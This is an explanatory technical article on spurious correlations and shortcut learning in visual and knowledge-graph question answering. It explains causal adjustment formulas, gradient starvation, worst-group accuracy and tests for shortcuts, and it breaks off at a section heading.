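# Spurious correlations in visual and knowledge-graph question answering, and how well causal attention, causal filters and counterfactual training remove them

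## Background: the two tasks and the causal terms

Visual question answering (VQA) means answering a question in words about an image. Knowledge-graph question answering (KGQA) means answering a question from a graph of facts, each consisting of an entity, a relation and another entity. Researchers train and score models for both tasks on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions with known answers. Every benchmark has its own regularities. For example, most bananas in photographs are yellow, so a model that answers "yellow" to every question about a banana's color will usually be right without using the photograph.

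A *spurious correlation* is a statistical link between input and answer that holds in the training data but is not part of what the task requires, so it can fail elsewhere. An example is the link between the word "banana" and the answer "yellow", which fails on a photograph of green bananas. A *shortcut* is a learned decision rule that relies on a spurious correlation. Networks learn shortcuts because ordinary training rewards any rule that predicts the training answers.

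Many of the proposed remedies come from causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to distinguish the effect of one variable on another from an association between them. Understanding these remedies requires a basic idea of how the models work and a few causal terms.

### Visual question answering

*VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) set out visual question answering in the form that most later work uses. A system receives an image and a free-form question, such as "What kind of cheese is on the pizza?", and must answer in words. The dataset has 204,721 photographs, with three questions for each photograph and ten answers to each question, all from different people. A system gets full marks for an answer that at least three of the ten people gave, two thirds if two people gave it, and one third if only one did. Single words make up 89% of the answers for photographs.

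Because answers are short, the system can choose one from a fixed list instead of composing it, which turns question answering into classification. Agrawal and colleagues used the 1,000 most frequent answers because these covered about 83% of all answers in the dataset, and they accepted that their system would always fail on the rest.

The model that won the 2017 VQA Challenge has the same general design, with a better treatment of the image. Anderson, He and colleagues (2017), in *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering*, introduced it, and Teney, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Tips and Tricks for Visual Question Answering*, gave the full specification. It works in five steps:

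1. A recurrent network reads the question word by word, up to 14 words, and ends with a vector $q$ of 512 numbers that represents the whole question.
2. An object detector picks out regions of the image, typically one for each object it finds, and describes each region $i$ by a vector $v_i$ of 2,048 numbers. Depending on the version there are 36 regions or a varying number up to 100.
3. An attention module compares each region with the question, gives it a weight, and adds up the region vectors in proportion to their weights. The result is a single vector for the image.
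4. The network passes the question vector and the image vector through one layer each and multiplies the results element by element.
5. A classifier turns the product into a score between 0 and 1 for each of 3,129 candidate answers, and the highest score wins. The candidates are all the correct answers that occur more than eight times in the training set.

The detector is trained beforehand and stays fixed, while the rest of the model learns from examples of an image, a question and the correct answer. The model reached 70.3% accuracy on the second version of the VQA dataset. It matters here mainly because many of the remedies build on it. Under the name UpDn, it is the base model for most of the methods that *Counterfactual VQA* (Niu, Tang and colleagues, 2020) compares.

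The five steps don't force the network to use the image. The question reaches the classifier by its own route, so the network can learn from the question alone which of the 3,129 answers usually follow a question of that kind. The distribution of answers given only the question is the *language prior*. It can be very informative. Niu and colleagues report that answering "tennis" to every question about sports is correct about 40% of the time on the first version of the dataset.

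Current multimodal language models write their answers in words and need no fixed list of answers. The survey *From Image to Language* (2023) defines VQA as generating a text answer to a text question about any visual input, including video and slides. The causal methods from around 2020 mostly assume the older setup with a fixed list, and their formulas operate on the scores of the answers in that list.

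### Attention as queries, keys and values

Several of the remedies alter step 3, so it needs a closer look. The usual description of attention has three ingredients. There is a *query* $q$, which encodes what the network is currently looking for. Each available item, here an image region, has a *key* $k_i$, which the module compares with the query, and a *value* $v_i$, which is the content it passes on. In the notation of Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Attention for Vision-Language Tasks*, the weight $\alpha_i$ of an item depends on the match $q^T k_i$ between query and key, and the output is the weighted sum of the values:

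$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(q^T k_i)}{\sum_j \exp(q^T k_j)}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i$$

The fraction is the softmax function. It makes all weights positive and makes them add up to 1.

For the question "What color is the hydrant?", the detector might find a hydrant, a stretch of pavement and a parked car, which match the question with scores of 3, 1 and 0. The softmax turns these scores into weights of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The output is then mostly the hydrant's vector, which the classifier can use to name a color.

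In the 2017 model, the question vector is the query, and each region's vector is both its key and its value. The model computes the match with a small trained layer instead of the product $q^T k_i$. In self-attention, the queries come from the same set of items as the keys, so the model compares each region with all the others.

Training supervises only the network's final answer, not which region it should use for a given question. The weights therefore take whatever values help predict the answer. According to Yang and colleagues, this is how spurious correlations enter. In their example from image captioning, many training images show a person riding a horse, so the network learns to connect "person" with "horse". Given a picture of a person driving a carriage, it makes the same connection, ignores the carriage and produces "riding".

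### Knowledge-graph question answering

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object. *Complex Knowledge Base Question Answering* (Lan, He and colleagues, 2021) uses a talk show as its running example. The question "Who was the nominee of The Jeff Probst Show?" needs one fact, (The Jeff Probst Show, nominee, Jeff Probst), whose object is the answer. A harder question, which asks for the first wife of the TV producer nominated for the show, needs several facts. The system has to go from the show to its nominee, check that the nominee is a TV producer, follow the relation "spouse", and pick the earliest marriage, which leads to Shelley Wright, whom Probst married in 1996. Researchers call this multi-hop reasoning, with one hop for each relation followed.

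Both main types of system first link a name in the question to an entity in the graph, called the topic entity (here the show). A semantic-parsing system then translates the question into a formal query and runs it on the graph. A retrieval-based system instead extracts the part of the graph around the topic entity, scores the entities in it against the question, and returns the highest-scoring ones.

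Systems that use language models still frame the task this way. *MARS* (2026) describes a system that writes and executes a query in SPARQL, the standard query language for such graphs. *KG-Reasoner* (2026) describes one that starts from the topic entity and explores outward. It also notes that large graphs are often so sparse and incomplete that the answer lies several hops away.

In KGQA, the path from question to answer is unsupervised, as the attention weights are in VQA, because the training data generally consist of only questions and answers, as Lan and colleagues point out. Suppose the graph also lists Jeff Probst as the host of the show. A system that follows "host" when the question asks for the nominee gets the right answer and the same reward as one that follows "nominee", but it will give the wrong answer for a show whose nominee is not the host.

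### Causal graphs, confounders, mediators and do(X)

Ice cream sales and violent crime rise and fall together because hot weather increases both. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016) use this example in *The Effects of Interventions* to introduce the term *confounder*, a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate even if neither affects the other.

A *causal graph* records assumptions of this kind. Each variable is a point, an arrow from one variable to another stands for a direct effect, and no chain of arrows may lead back to where it started. For the ice cream example the graph is

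sales ← temperature → crime

with no arrow between sales and crime. The missing arrows carry the real commitments. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, stresses that the substantive assumptions in a diagram are negative ones, claims that one thing does *not* directly affect another. Such claims come from knowledge of the subject, and data alone cannot supply all of them.

A *mediator* is a variable on the path from cause to effect, as M is in X → M → Y. In Niu and colleagues' graph for VQA, the image and the question affect the answer through a mediator, the knowledge that the model extracts from both together. The question also has a direct arrow to the answer, which represents the language bias.

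An *intervention*, written do(X = x), sets a variable to a value from outside. Observing that X has the value x is a different matter. Someone who observes low ice cream sales has learned that the weather is probably cool and can expect less crime. Someone who shuts all the ice cream shops also gets low sales, but the weather stays as it was and so does the crime rate. In the graph, do(X = x) amounts to deleting every arrow that points into X and leaving the rest alone. Pearl's formal version treats each variable as the output of an equation, whose inputs are the variable's direct causes and a random disturbance. The intervention strikes out the equation for X and puts the constant x in its place. (The 1995 paper writes set(x) where later work writes do(x).)

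So $P(Y \mid X)$ and $P(Y \mid do(X))$ can differ, and we can estimate only $P(Y \mid X)$ directly from a dataset. Both formulas below compute $P(Y \mid do(X))$ from observed data, under certain assumptions about the graph.

### The back-door formula

Suppose a VQA dataset has 1,000 photographs, each with a question about the weather. Half of the photographs show beaches and half show streets. A surfboard is visible in 80% of the beach photographs and 20% of the street photographs. The answer "sunny" is correct for 90% of the beach photographs and 40% of the street photographs, whether or not there is a surfboard. Let X be the presence of a surfboard, C the scene, and Y whether "sunny" is correct. The causal graph is X ← C → Y, so the scene is a confounder.

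| | Beach photographs | Street photographs | "Sunny" correct, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surfboard visible | 400, of which 360 sunny | 100, of which 40 sunny | 400 of 500 (80%) |
| No surfboard | 100, of which 90 sunny | 400, of which 160 sunny | 250 of 500 (50%) |

Sunny weather is 30 percentage points more common in the photographs with a surfboard, so the surfboard looks like strong evidence of sun. A network trained on these photographs could well learn the shortcut of inferring sunny weather from a surfboard. But adding a surfboard to a street photograph would not change the weather in it.

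*Back-door adjustment* removes the difference:

$$P(Y \mid do(X)) = \sum_c P(Y \mid X, c)\, P(c)$$

The adjusted rate is calculated by finding how often "sunny" is correct in each scene $c$, with or without a surfboard, and averaging over the scenes, weighted by each scene's share of the whole dataset. With a surfboard this gives 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.65. The rates within each scene do not depend on the surfboard, so the adjusted rate without one is also 65%, and the surfboard has no effect.

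The adjustment differs from ordinary conditioning only in its weights. Ordinary conditioning weights each scene by $P(c \mid X)$, its share *among photographs with a surfboard*, which gives 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.80. The adjustment uses $P(c)$, the scene's share among all photographs. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell justify this by what an intervention leaves unchanged. Putting surfboards into photographs regardless of scene changes neither the proportion of beaches nor how the weather depends on the scene. It removes the link between scene and surfboard, so the scenes among surfboard photographs then have the same proportions as the scenes overall.

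The surfboard is still a useful clue within this dataset. A person who knew about the surfboard but could not see the scene should still guess "sunny". The same guess can mislead in a different dataset. Suppose that in a new set of photographs, again half beaches and half streets, the streets are full of surf shops, so that surfboards appear in 80% of the street photographs and 20% of the beach photographs. "Sunny" is still correct for 90% of the beach photographs and 40% of the street photographs, but it is now correct for only 50% of the photographs with a surfboard, compared with 80% of those without.

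Adjustment can reverse a conclusion as well as cancel one. In a drug example from Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 93% of men recovered with the drug and 87% without it, compared with 73% and 69% of women. Women recovered less often than men with or without the drug, and they took it more often, so the pooled data make the drug look harmful. Adjusted for sex, the recovery rates are 83.2% with the drug and 78.2% without it.

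The formula is valid only if C meets Pearl's back-door criterion. No variable in C may be an effect of X, direct or indirect, and C must block every back-door path, which is a path between X and Y that begins with an arrow pointing into X. A path is blocked if it runs through a member of C in a chain (→ C →) or a fork (← C →). A path on which two arrows collide (→ M ←) is already blocked, but adjusting for M, or for an effect of M, opens it.

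The rule against adjusting for effects of X is easy to break by accident. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell give the example of a drug that works partly by changing blood pressure, which the investigators measure at the end of the study. Blood pressure is then a mediator, and adjusting for it gives a wrong estimate of the drug's effect, so adjusting for more variables is not always safer.

The data must also contain every combination that the sum uses. If no street photograph had a surfboard, the sum would lack a rate for surfboards on streets. Pearl's theorem rules this out by assuming that every combination of values has a probability above zero.

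The surfboard example is also easier than real VQA because someone has recorded the scene. In real VQA, a network receives whole images, with the surfboard, the scene and everything else mixed together and mostly unlabeled. To use the back-door formula, researchers have to decide what counts as C and then find a way to estimate it.

### The front-door formula

*Front-door adjustment* is meant for the case where the confounder is unobserved. It uses a mediator Z in its place. Pearl's theorem gives three conditions:

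- Z intercepts every directed path from X to Y, so X affects Y only through Z.
- There is no back-door path between X and Z. (Later statements, such as the one by Javidian and Valtorta, in *An Illustrated Proof of Front-Door Adjustment Theorem*, rule out only unblocked ones.)
- X blocks every back-door path between Z and Y.

If these hold, and again every combination of values has a probability above zero, then

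$$P(Y \mid do(X = x)) = \sum_z P(z \mid x) \sum_{x'} P(Y \mid x', z)\, P(x')$$

The inner sum gives the effect of Z on Y. For each value $z$ of the mediator, it takes how often Y occurs with that $z$ at each possible input $x'$, including inputs other than $x$, and averages these frequencies, weighted by how common each input is in the whole population. The outer sum then averages the results over $z$, weighted by how often the input of interest, $x$, leads to each $z$.

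Pearl's illustration is smoking (X), tar in the lungs (Z) and lung cancer (Y), with an unobserved gene that might cause both a craving for nicotine and cancer. Khamseh, in *Methods for Causal Inference*, works through it with invented numbers that are deliberately misleading. Tar deposits are found in 380 of 400 smokers and 20 of 400 non-smokers. Among smokers, 15% of those with tar and 10% of those without have cancer. Among non-smokers, the corresponding rates are 95% and 90%. At face value, smoking appears to protect against cancer, since about 15% of smokers have it, compared with about 90% of non-smokers.

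The inner sum averages over smokers and non-smokers, who each make up half the population. This gives a risk of 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.55 with tar and 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.50 without it. The outer sum weights these two risks by how often smokers and non-smokers have tar. The result is 0.95 × 0.55 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 54.75% for smoking and 0.05 × 0.55 + 0.95 × 0.50 = 50.25% for not smoking. Smoking therefore raises the risk by 4.5 percentage points, which we can calculate without observing the gene.

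This makes the formula attractive for VQA, where nobody can list all the confounders. Yang and colleagues build an attention module on it, with the selected image regions taking the place of the tar. But the formula's conditions are demanding. If smoking also caused cancer by a route that bypassed tar, Z would not intercept every causal path from X to Y. If the gene also affected how much tar the lungs retain, it would open a back-door path between X and Z, and another between Z and Y that X does not block. In both cases the formula can still be computed, but the answer is generally wrong.

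## Why training on benchmark data produces shortcuts

### Where the regularities come from

The people who wrote the questions for the first VQA dataset could see the photograph, and people mostly ask about what they can see. Someone looking at a picture of a clock tower may ask whether the picture contains one, but hardly anyone asks that about a picture of a kitchen. This is called visual priming bias. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports that answering "yes" to every question that begins "Do you see a ..." scores 87%, without using the rest of the question or the image. For questions that begin "Is there a clock", "yes" is right 98% of the time.

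The choice of photographs adds more regularities. The photographs come from COCO, a collection of pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) notes that a surprising number show people surfing or playing Wii, and that the collection centers on the 80 kinds of object that COCO labels. The choice of photographs presumably also explains why "tennis" is so often the right answer to questions about sports.

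Some regularities hold in the world itself, so a different sample of photographs would not remove them. For a later version of the dataset, Goyal and colleagues showed workers 24 photographs similar to the original and asked them to pick one that would change the answer to the question. The workers found none for 22% of the questions. Sometimes the object was small and the similar photographs didn't contain it. In other cases the alternative was rare, such as a banana that is not yellow.

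### Skewed frequencies and skewed answers

A dataset can be skewed within one modality, meaning within the images, the questions or the answers alone. In the data of Agrawal and colleagues, "yes" makes up 22.8% of all answers and "no" 15.4%, while the next most frequent answer, "2", makes up 3.2%. The language prior is a skew in the answers *given the question*, and either kind of skew can exist without the other. Suppose 100 questions ask "Is there a clock?" and 98 of the answers are "yes", while another 100 ask "Is the woman flying?" and 98 of the answers are "no". The answers are balanced overall, so a system that ignores the question can't beat 50%, but one that reads only the question gets 98%. Goyal and colleagues therefore argue that a dataset has to balance the answers for each question, not just overall.

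Baselines on the first VQA dataset show how much the question contributes. Answering "yes" to everything scored 27.4%, and a network that received only the question scored 48.2%. Adding the image to a similar network raised the score to 54.4%. The best system in the same tests, a more elaborate design, reached 60.4%. The question therefore added about 21 points over always answering "yes", and the image added about 6 more in a comparable network.

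### Rules that an ordinary test cannot separate

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on the training data and on *in-distribution* tests but fails on *out-of-distribution* tests. In-distribution tests use data with the same statistics as the training data, while out-of-distribution tests use data with deliberately different statistics.

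A small network trained to tell stars from moons learned their positions instead of their shapes. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same layout but fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere. At least three rules fit the training images: one based on shape, one on position, and one on the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the images favors the shape rule, although it is the one people have in mind. A convolutional network, which processes all parts of an image in the same way, could not have learned the position rule. What a network learns therefore depends on its design and training as well as on the data.

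### Why a low average error rewards the easy feature

In a training set of 1,000 examples with two equally common labels, an easy feature might agree with the label in 950 examples and a hard feature in all 1,000. In VQA, the easy feature might be the wording of the question and the hard one the content of the relevant image region. Guessing gives an error rate of 50%. Using the easy feature alone reduces it to 5%, so adding the hard feature can reduce it by only 5 more points.

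Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which is smoother than the error rate. For each example, the loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the correct label. Training changes the network in small steps. Each example pushes the network's score toward the correct label with a strength of $1 - p$, the size of the gradient. The hard feature agrees with every label, so all the examples push the network toward it, and the total push is the sum of $1 - p$ over the examples.

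| Stage of training | $p$ on the 950 examples | $p$ on the 50 exceptions | Total push toward the hard feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 475 + 25 = 500 |
| Easy feature fitted | 0.95 | 0.05 | 47.5 + 47.5 = 95 |
| Exceptions memorized | 0.99 | 0.99 | 9.5 + 0.5 = 10 |

In the second row, the network relies on the easy feature with 95% confidence, the level that minimizes the loss. Each of the 950 examples now pushes a tenth as hard as it did at the start. The 50 exceptions still push hard, and the network can respond by learning the hard feature. But a large network also has ample capacity to memorize them, using incidental details that are useless for other examples. Its training accuracy is then 100%, and little remains to push it toward the hard feature.

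If a network relies only on an easy feature that matches the label in 95% of training examples, it will be right 95% of the time on new data with the same statistics. All of its errors will be on examples where the feature and the label disagree. On a dataset where they agree only half the time, the network will do no better than guessing.

The arithmetic alone doesn't determine what the network will learn at the second stage. If both features were equally accessible, the hard one would get slightly more push from the start (500 against 475 − 25 = 450), because it is the better predictor. The argument also has to assume that networks learn some features much sooner than others.

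### Simplicity bias and gradient starvation

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested this premise on a dataset much like the one above. They measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary between the classes needs. The easy feature needed one piece and could predict the label with 95% accuracy. Each hard feature needed six pieces, because it arranged the two classes in seven alternating bands, but it could predict the label perfectly.

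Networks with one or two hidden layers reached 98% to 99.9% accuracy in training and about 95% on the test. Scrambling the easy feature in the test data reduced accuracy to 50%, while scrambling all the hard features made no difference. The networks could learn the hard features, since they reached 100% on the test when the data lacked the easy one. An extensive search over training settings did not change the result.

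When the same group joined handwritten digits to photographs of cars or trucks, four standard image networks similarly used only the digit. But these data are artificial, as Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. Researchers chose them because separate features are hard to define in ordinary photographs. Morwani and colleagues define the bias rigorously and establish it for networks with one hidden layer. It is an extrapolation to say that networks ignore the harder features of real photographs just as completely.

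The shrinking push in the table is called *gradient starvation*, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, proved a version of it. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the strengths of two features in the training data, with $s_1 > s_2$, and let $z_2^*$ be the trained network's response to the weaker one. Then

$$\frac{dz_2^*}{d(s_1^2)} < 0,$$

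so strengthening the first feature makes the network respond less to the second. The proof assumes two classes, two slightly coupled features and a network so wide that its output is nearly linear in its parameters.

Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chess book that marks the best move in every position with a red arrow. Once a network learns to read the arrows, it can find all the moves, and training no longer pushes it to learn chess. They see the failure to learn chess as the harm, since knowing about the arrows does no damage by itself.

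Their experiments give this some support. They added a penalty on large output scores, which in their theory stops one feature from starving another. They tested it on classifying hair as blond or dark in CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which fewer than 1% of the training images showed blond men. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 40% to 83%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. In another experiment, with digits whose color was misleading at test time, the penalized network still learned the color but also learned the shape, and test accuracy rose from 24% to 68%. That result is optimistic because they tuned the method on the test condition.

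*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that in image networks, shallow layers contribute to shortcuts mostly by encoding the spurious feature, and deep layers mostly by losing the intended one. Since the shortcut is spread over the whole network, changing a single module, such as an attention layer, may well leave part of it in place.

### Waterbirds and the worst group

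Waterbirds is the standard image dataset for studying such failures. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

They divided the test images into four groups, one for each combination of bird and background, and reported *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where the network did worst. A standard network got every training image right and averaged 97.3% accuracy on the test images, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. So the network had fitted the exceptions in training without learning a rule that worked for new ones, as in the last row of the table above.

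Larger networks can make shortcut learning worse, as Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. They gave each group the same total weight in training, so that a model that ignored the rare groups would have a high training loss. On Waterbirds, a small model that could not fit all the training data had a worst-group error of 26.6%, while models large enough to fit all of it had worst-group errors of at least 42.4%.

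Their explanation is that training favors the solution that needs the least memorizing. A model that uses the background has to memorize only the $n_{\min}$ exceptions. A model that uses the bird has no such exceptions, but birds are harder to recognize than backgrounds, so it has to memorize some fixed fraction of all $n$ images. In a simplified linear setting, they prove that the squared size of the weights $w$ satisfies

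$$\|w_{\text{background}}\|^2 \le a + b\, n_{\min}, \qquad \|w_{\text{bird}}\|^2 \ge c\, n$$

for positive constants $a$, $b$ and $c$. Among the solutions that fit all the data, training tends toward the one with the smallest weights. If the exceptions are rare enough, this is the solution that uses the background.

Training can favor a shortcut that needs smaller weights, even when the features don't differ in noise. In the linear experiments of *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023), a reliable feature predicted the label perfectly. The shortcut was imperfect but had larger numerical values, so it needed smaller weights. The trained model used the shortcut where it worked and overfitted the remaining examples. Its training loss was about one billionth, so incomplete training does not explain the result.

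If the share of exceptions is what matters, throwing data away should help, and it did. Sagawa and colleagues discarded images from the larger groups of CelebA until all groups were the same size, which left 3.4% of the data. A large network trained on this remainder had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small model trained on everything. (This requires knowing which group each image belongs to, as do several of the training methods that adjust for confounders.)

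The finding about model size applies to training with equal group weights. Without equal weights, Sagawa and colleagues found poor worst-group results for both small and large models. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021) also trained models without equal weights and found that larger models generally did not worsen worst-group results. On Waterbirds, larger models pretrained on other images did better on the worst group.

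### When a correlation deserves to be called spurious

Statisticians usually call a correlation spurious if it is not causal, as *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) explains. The link between ice cream sales and crime is spurious in this sense.

This definition helps less with the link between question and answer, because the question does affect the correct answer. Replacing "What color are the bananas?" with "How many bananas are there?" changes the answer from a color to a number. Niu and colleagues therefore distinguish good language context, such as "what color" narrowing the answers to colors, from bad language bias, such as tying bananas to yellow. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the link would hold for any image. "What color" requires a color for any image because of what the words mean, but "banana" goes with "yellow" only while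 most of the photographs show ripe bananas.

A question-only network scores 48.2% on the first VQA dataset through both harmful bias and useful knowledge. Part of the score comes from knowing that "Is there ..." calls for "yes" or "no", which any competent system should know. A remedy that removed everything a model can predict from the question would also remove this knowledge.

Some cases are harder to classify. "Yellow" is a sensible guess for the color of a banana in a black-and-white photograph. The prior becomes a fault when a system still answers "yellow" for a color photograph that plainly shows green bananas. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays partly by recognizing the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and using that hospital's rate of pneumonia. A doctor can reasonably take local rates into account too, but the network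 had learned little about pneumonia itself and did badly on scans from new hospitals. How much harm a prior does depends on where people will use the system. Pezeshki and colleagues similarly note that gradient starvation, in which a network ignores weaker features in favor of a dominant one, can even protect against overfitting if the dominant feature is as reliable in use as it was in training.

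### Whether scale removes the problem

Geirhos and colleagues wrote in 2020 that shortcut opportunities do not disappear when datasets grow by some orders of magnitude. Work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that this is still true, but that more data can reduce how much models rely on shortcuts. Increasing model size helps less reliably.

The toy dataset gives some idea why. With ten times as many examples from the same source, the easy feature would still be right 95% of the time, but there would be 500 exceptions to memorize instead of 50. Memorizing the extra exceptions is harder if the network stays the same size, and a larger network makes it easier.

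*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) reports the broadest test. It compares 194 public models of the CLIP type, which turn images and captions into vectors and classify an image by finding the caption with the closest vector. The models had up to 3.6 billion parameters and were trained on between 13 million and 12.8 billion image-text pairs, with no further training for the tests. ImageNet tested general object recognition. CelebA tested a single misleading cue, gender. UrbanCars tested two at once, the background and a nearby object, by placing city and country cars on city or country backgrounds next to an object such as a traffic light or a cow. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 would mean that ranking the models by size or amount of training data gives exactly the same order as ranking them by score.

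| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

On the UrbanCars images where both cues matched the car, model size correlated with better performance (0.52). This correlation was much weaker (0.16) on images where both cues were misleading. The correlation between performance and the amount of data was about the same in both cases.

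These are correlations across models that differ in many ways, so Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size. Worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 4.2 points lower on average for the larger model, but it rose in 12 comparisons and fell in 13. In one series of four models, it was 72.8%, 48.8%, 70.0% and 78.4% from smallest to largest. Because the results vary so much, the average is weak evidence that increasing size does harm, but it is decent evidence that increasing size doesn't reliably help.

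For models trained on unfiltered web data, average worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars rose from 21% with 13 million pairs to 62% with about a billion, but was still only 61% with 12.8 billion. The models trained on the least data recognized almost nothing on ImageNet, so much of the early rise probably reflects general competence. Sarridis and colleagues also report that models trained on a curated dataset of about two billion pairs averaged 25 points higher than those trained on an unfiltered one of similar size, and they attribute the gap to curation alone. The averages don't establish this, because they cover different models, and models trained on another curated dataset of about the same size scored 16 points below those trained on the first.

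In *From What to How* (2025), by contrast, larger CLIP models were consistently better at distinguishing real members of a class from images that contained only a cue associated with it. This result fits the CelebA column better than the UrbanCars column, perhaps because most of these images contain only one misleading cue.

A drop in accuracy on unusual images can have causes other than a shortcut. CLIP models lose more than 5 points of accuracy on CounterAnimals, a set of animal photographs with common and uncommon backgrounds. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) applied a method meant to remove the background's influence, and for some models the drop barely changed. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) traces much of the drop to differences in viewpoint and scale and to confusion between similar species.

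*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) is the closest test for multimodal language models that answer questions. It collects errors that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, made on real VQA benchmarks, and keeps those that could be traced to spurious correlations. The resulting benchmark covers 124 types of spurious correlation, each with one realistic and ten synthetic multiple-choice questions. The best of 15 models answered 37.1% correctly. This score doesn't measure accuracy in ordinary use, because the questions were built from GPT-4o's mistakes, and the tested models are older than current ones. But it shows that very large and varied training data had not removed these shortcuts by 2025. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples that targeted spurious correlations raised accuracy to 78.4%, and the improvement appeared to extend to correlations not covered in training.

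## How to test whether a visual question-answering model uses a shortcut

A shortcut raises a model's score on an ordinary benchmark, so a test for shortcuts has to either withhold the image or ask questions on which the shortcut leads to a wrong answer. It makes sense to begin with the tests that need no new data.

### Question-only baselines

A *question-only baseline*, or blind baseline, is a network that learns from the questions and answers alone. Goyal and colleagues trained one on the VQA v2 dataset and compared it with MCB, the winner of the 2016 VQA Challenge.

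| Type of answer | Question-only network | MCB |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 67.0% | 78.8% |
| Number | 31.6% | 38.3% |
| Other | 27.4% | 53.4% |
| All | 44.3% | 62.3% |

MCB beat the blind network by 26 points on "other" questions but by only 7 on questions about numbers, so the image apparently helped it little with counting.

A blind baseline measures how well a benchmark's questions can be answered without the image, but it can't establish whether a particular model ignores the image. MCB may well have used the image for questions that the blind network also got right. A model may also use shortcuts when the blind score is low, because some shortcuts depend on the image, such as inferring sunny weather from a surfboard.

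### Blank and swapped images

To test a particular model, one can ask it the same questions without the image. This needs no training, so it also suits multimodal language models. *ChemExplain* (2026), a multiple-choice chemistry benchmark, includes this test. Three models scored 74.0–78.5% with the images and 20.5–24.5% without them. The scores without images are about what guessing among four or five options would give, so shortcuts in the text can explain little of the scores with images.

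Other benchmarks come out worse. Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Believing*, audited benchmarks that measure language priors with images that contradict common expectations. A model without the image should get such questions wrong, but models could answer over 15% of the items correctly. Ma and colleagues give three reasons:

- Some models have no strong expectation and guess right by chance.
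- Some questions are badly worded. "What is unusual in this image?" hints at the odd answer, and "What color is the watermelon?" could refer to the flesh or the rind.
- Sometimes the supposedly surprising answer is what the model expects anyway. Different models agreed on the expected answer less than 80% of the time.

Accuracy on these benchmarks therefore overstates how well a model avoids relying on its priors, unless the evaluator first removes the questions that the model can answer without the image.

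A blank image can also directly reveal a model's prior, meaning how it tends to answer without visual evidence. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) showed models black images and asked whether they contained a given object. On one set of objects, Qwen2-VL answered "yes" 6.6% of the time, Llama 3.2 4.9% and LLaVA never. But a model may treat a black image differently from a photograph because it is an unfamiliar input.

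Replacing the photograph with one from another question avoids this problem. If the model gives the same answer for many different photographs, it is probably not using them. The new photograph has to fit the question ("What is the woman doing?" needs a woman) and have a different correct answer from the original, so one picked at random may not work.

### Paired images with different answers

VQA v2 consists largely of such swaps, because workers had to pick similar photographs that fit the question but changed its answer. Ten other people then answered the question for each new photograph, and their most common answer became the correct one. In about 9% of cases, it was the same as the original answer, because the people disagreed or the first worker had made a mistake. The dataset has about 1.1 million image-question pairs. Within each question type, the answers are spread more evenly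 than before, with 56% higher entropy on average.

When Goyal and colleagues trained MCB on the original dataset, it scored 60.4% on the original validation questions and 54.2% on the balanced ones. The score fell most on yes-or-no questions, from 81.2% to 70.4%. Training on the balanced data raised the overall score on the balanced questions to 59.1%, although about 60% of that gain came from twice as much data.

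Pairs also allow a stricter score, which counts a pair only if both answers are right. A model that ignores the image gives the same answer twice, so it gets one wrong and scores zero, as *Graph-Structured Representations for Visual Question Answering* (2016) notes for a similar dataset of drawn scenes. Goyal and colleagues tried this score on HieCoAtt, an attention model. Trained on the original data, it answered 50.3% of the balanced questions correctly but got both answers right for only 13.5% of the pairs. Roughly 25% would be expected if its errors on the two photographs were unrelated. It gave the same answer to both photographs in 59.9% of the pairs, and in 49.4% after training on balanced data.

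A model that gives the same answer for both photographs may still have used the image but missed the difference between them. That difference may be small, because workers picked the second photograph from those that an image network rated as most similar to the first.

Balancing also left much of the language prior in place, as the blind score of 44.3% shows. Many questions have no partner, and the remaining regularities are the same in the training and test data, so a model can still raise its test score by learning them.

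### Splits with changed answer distributions

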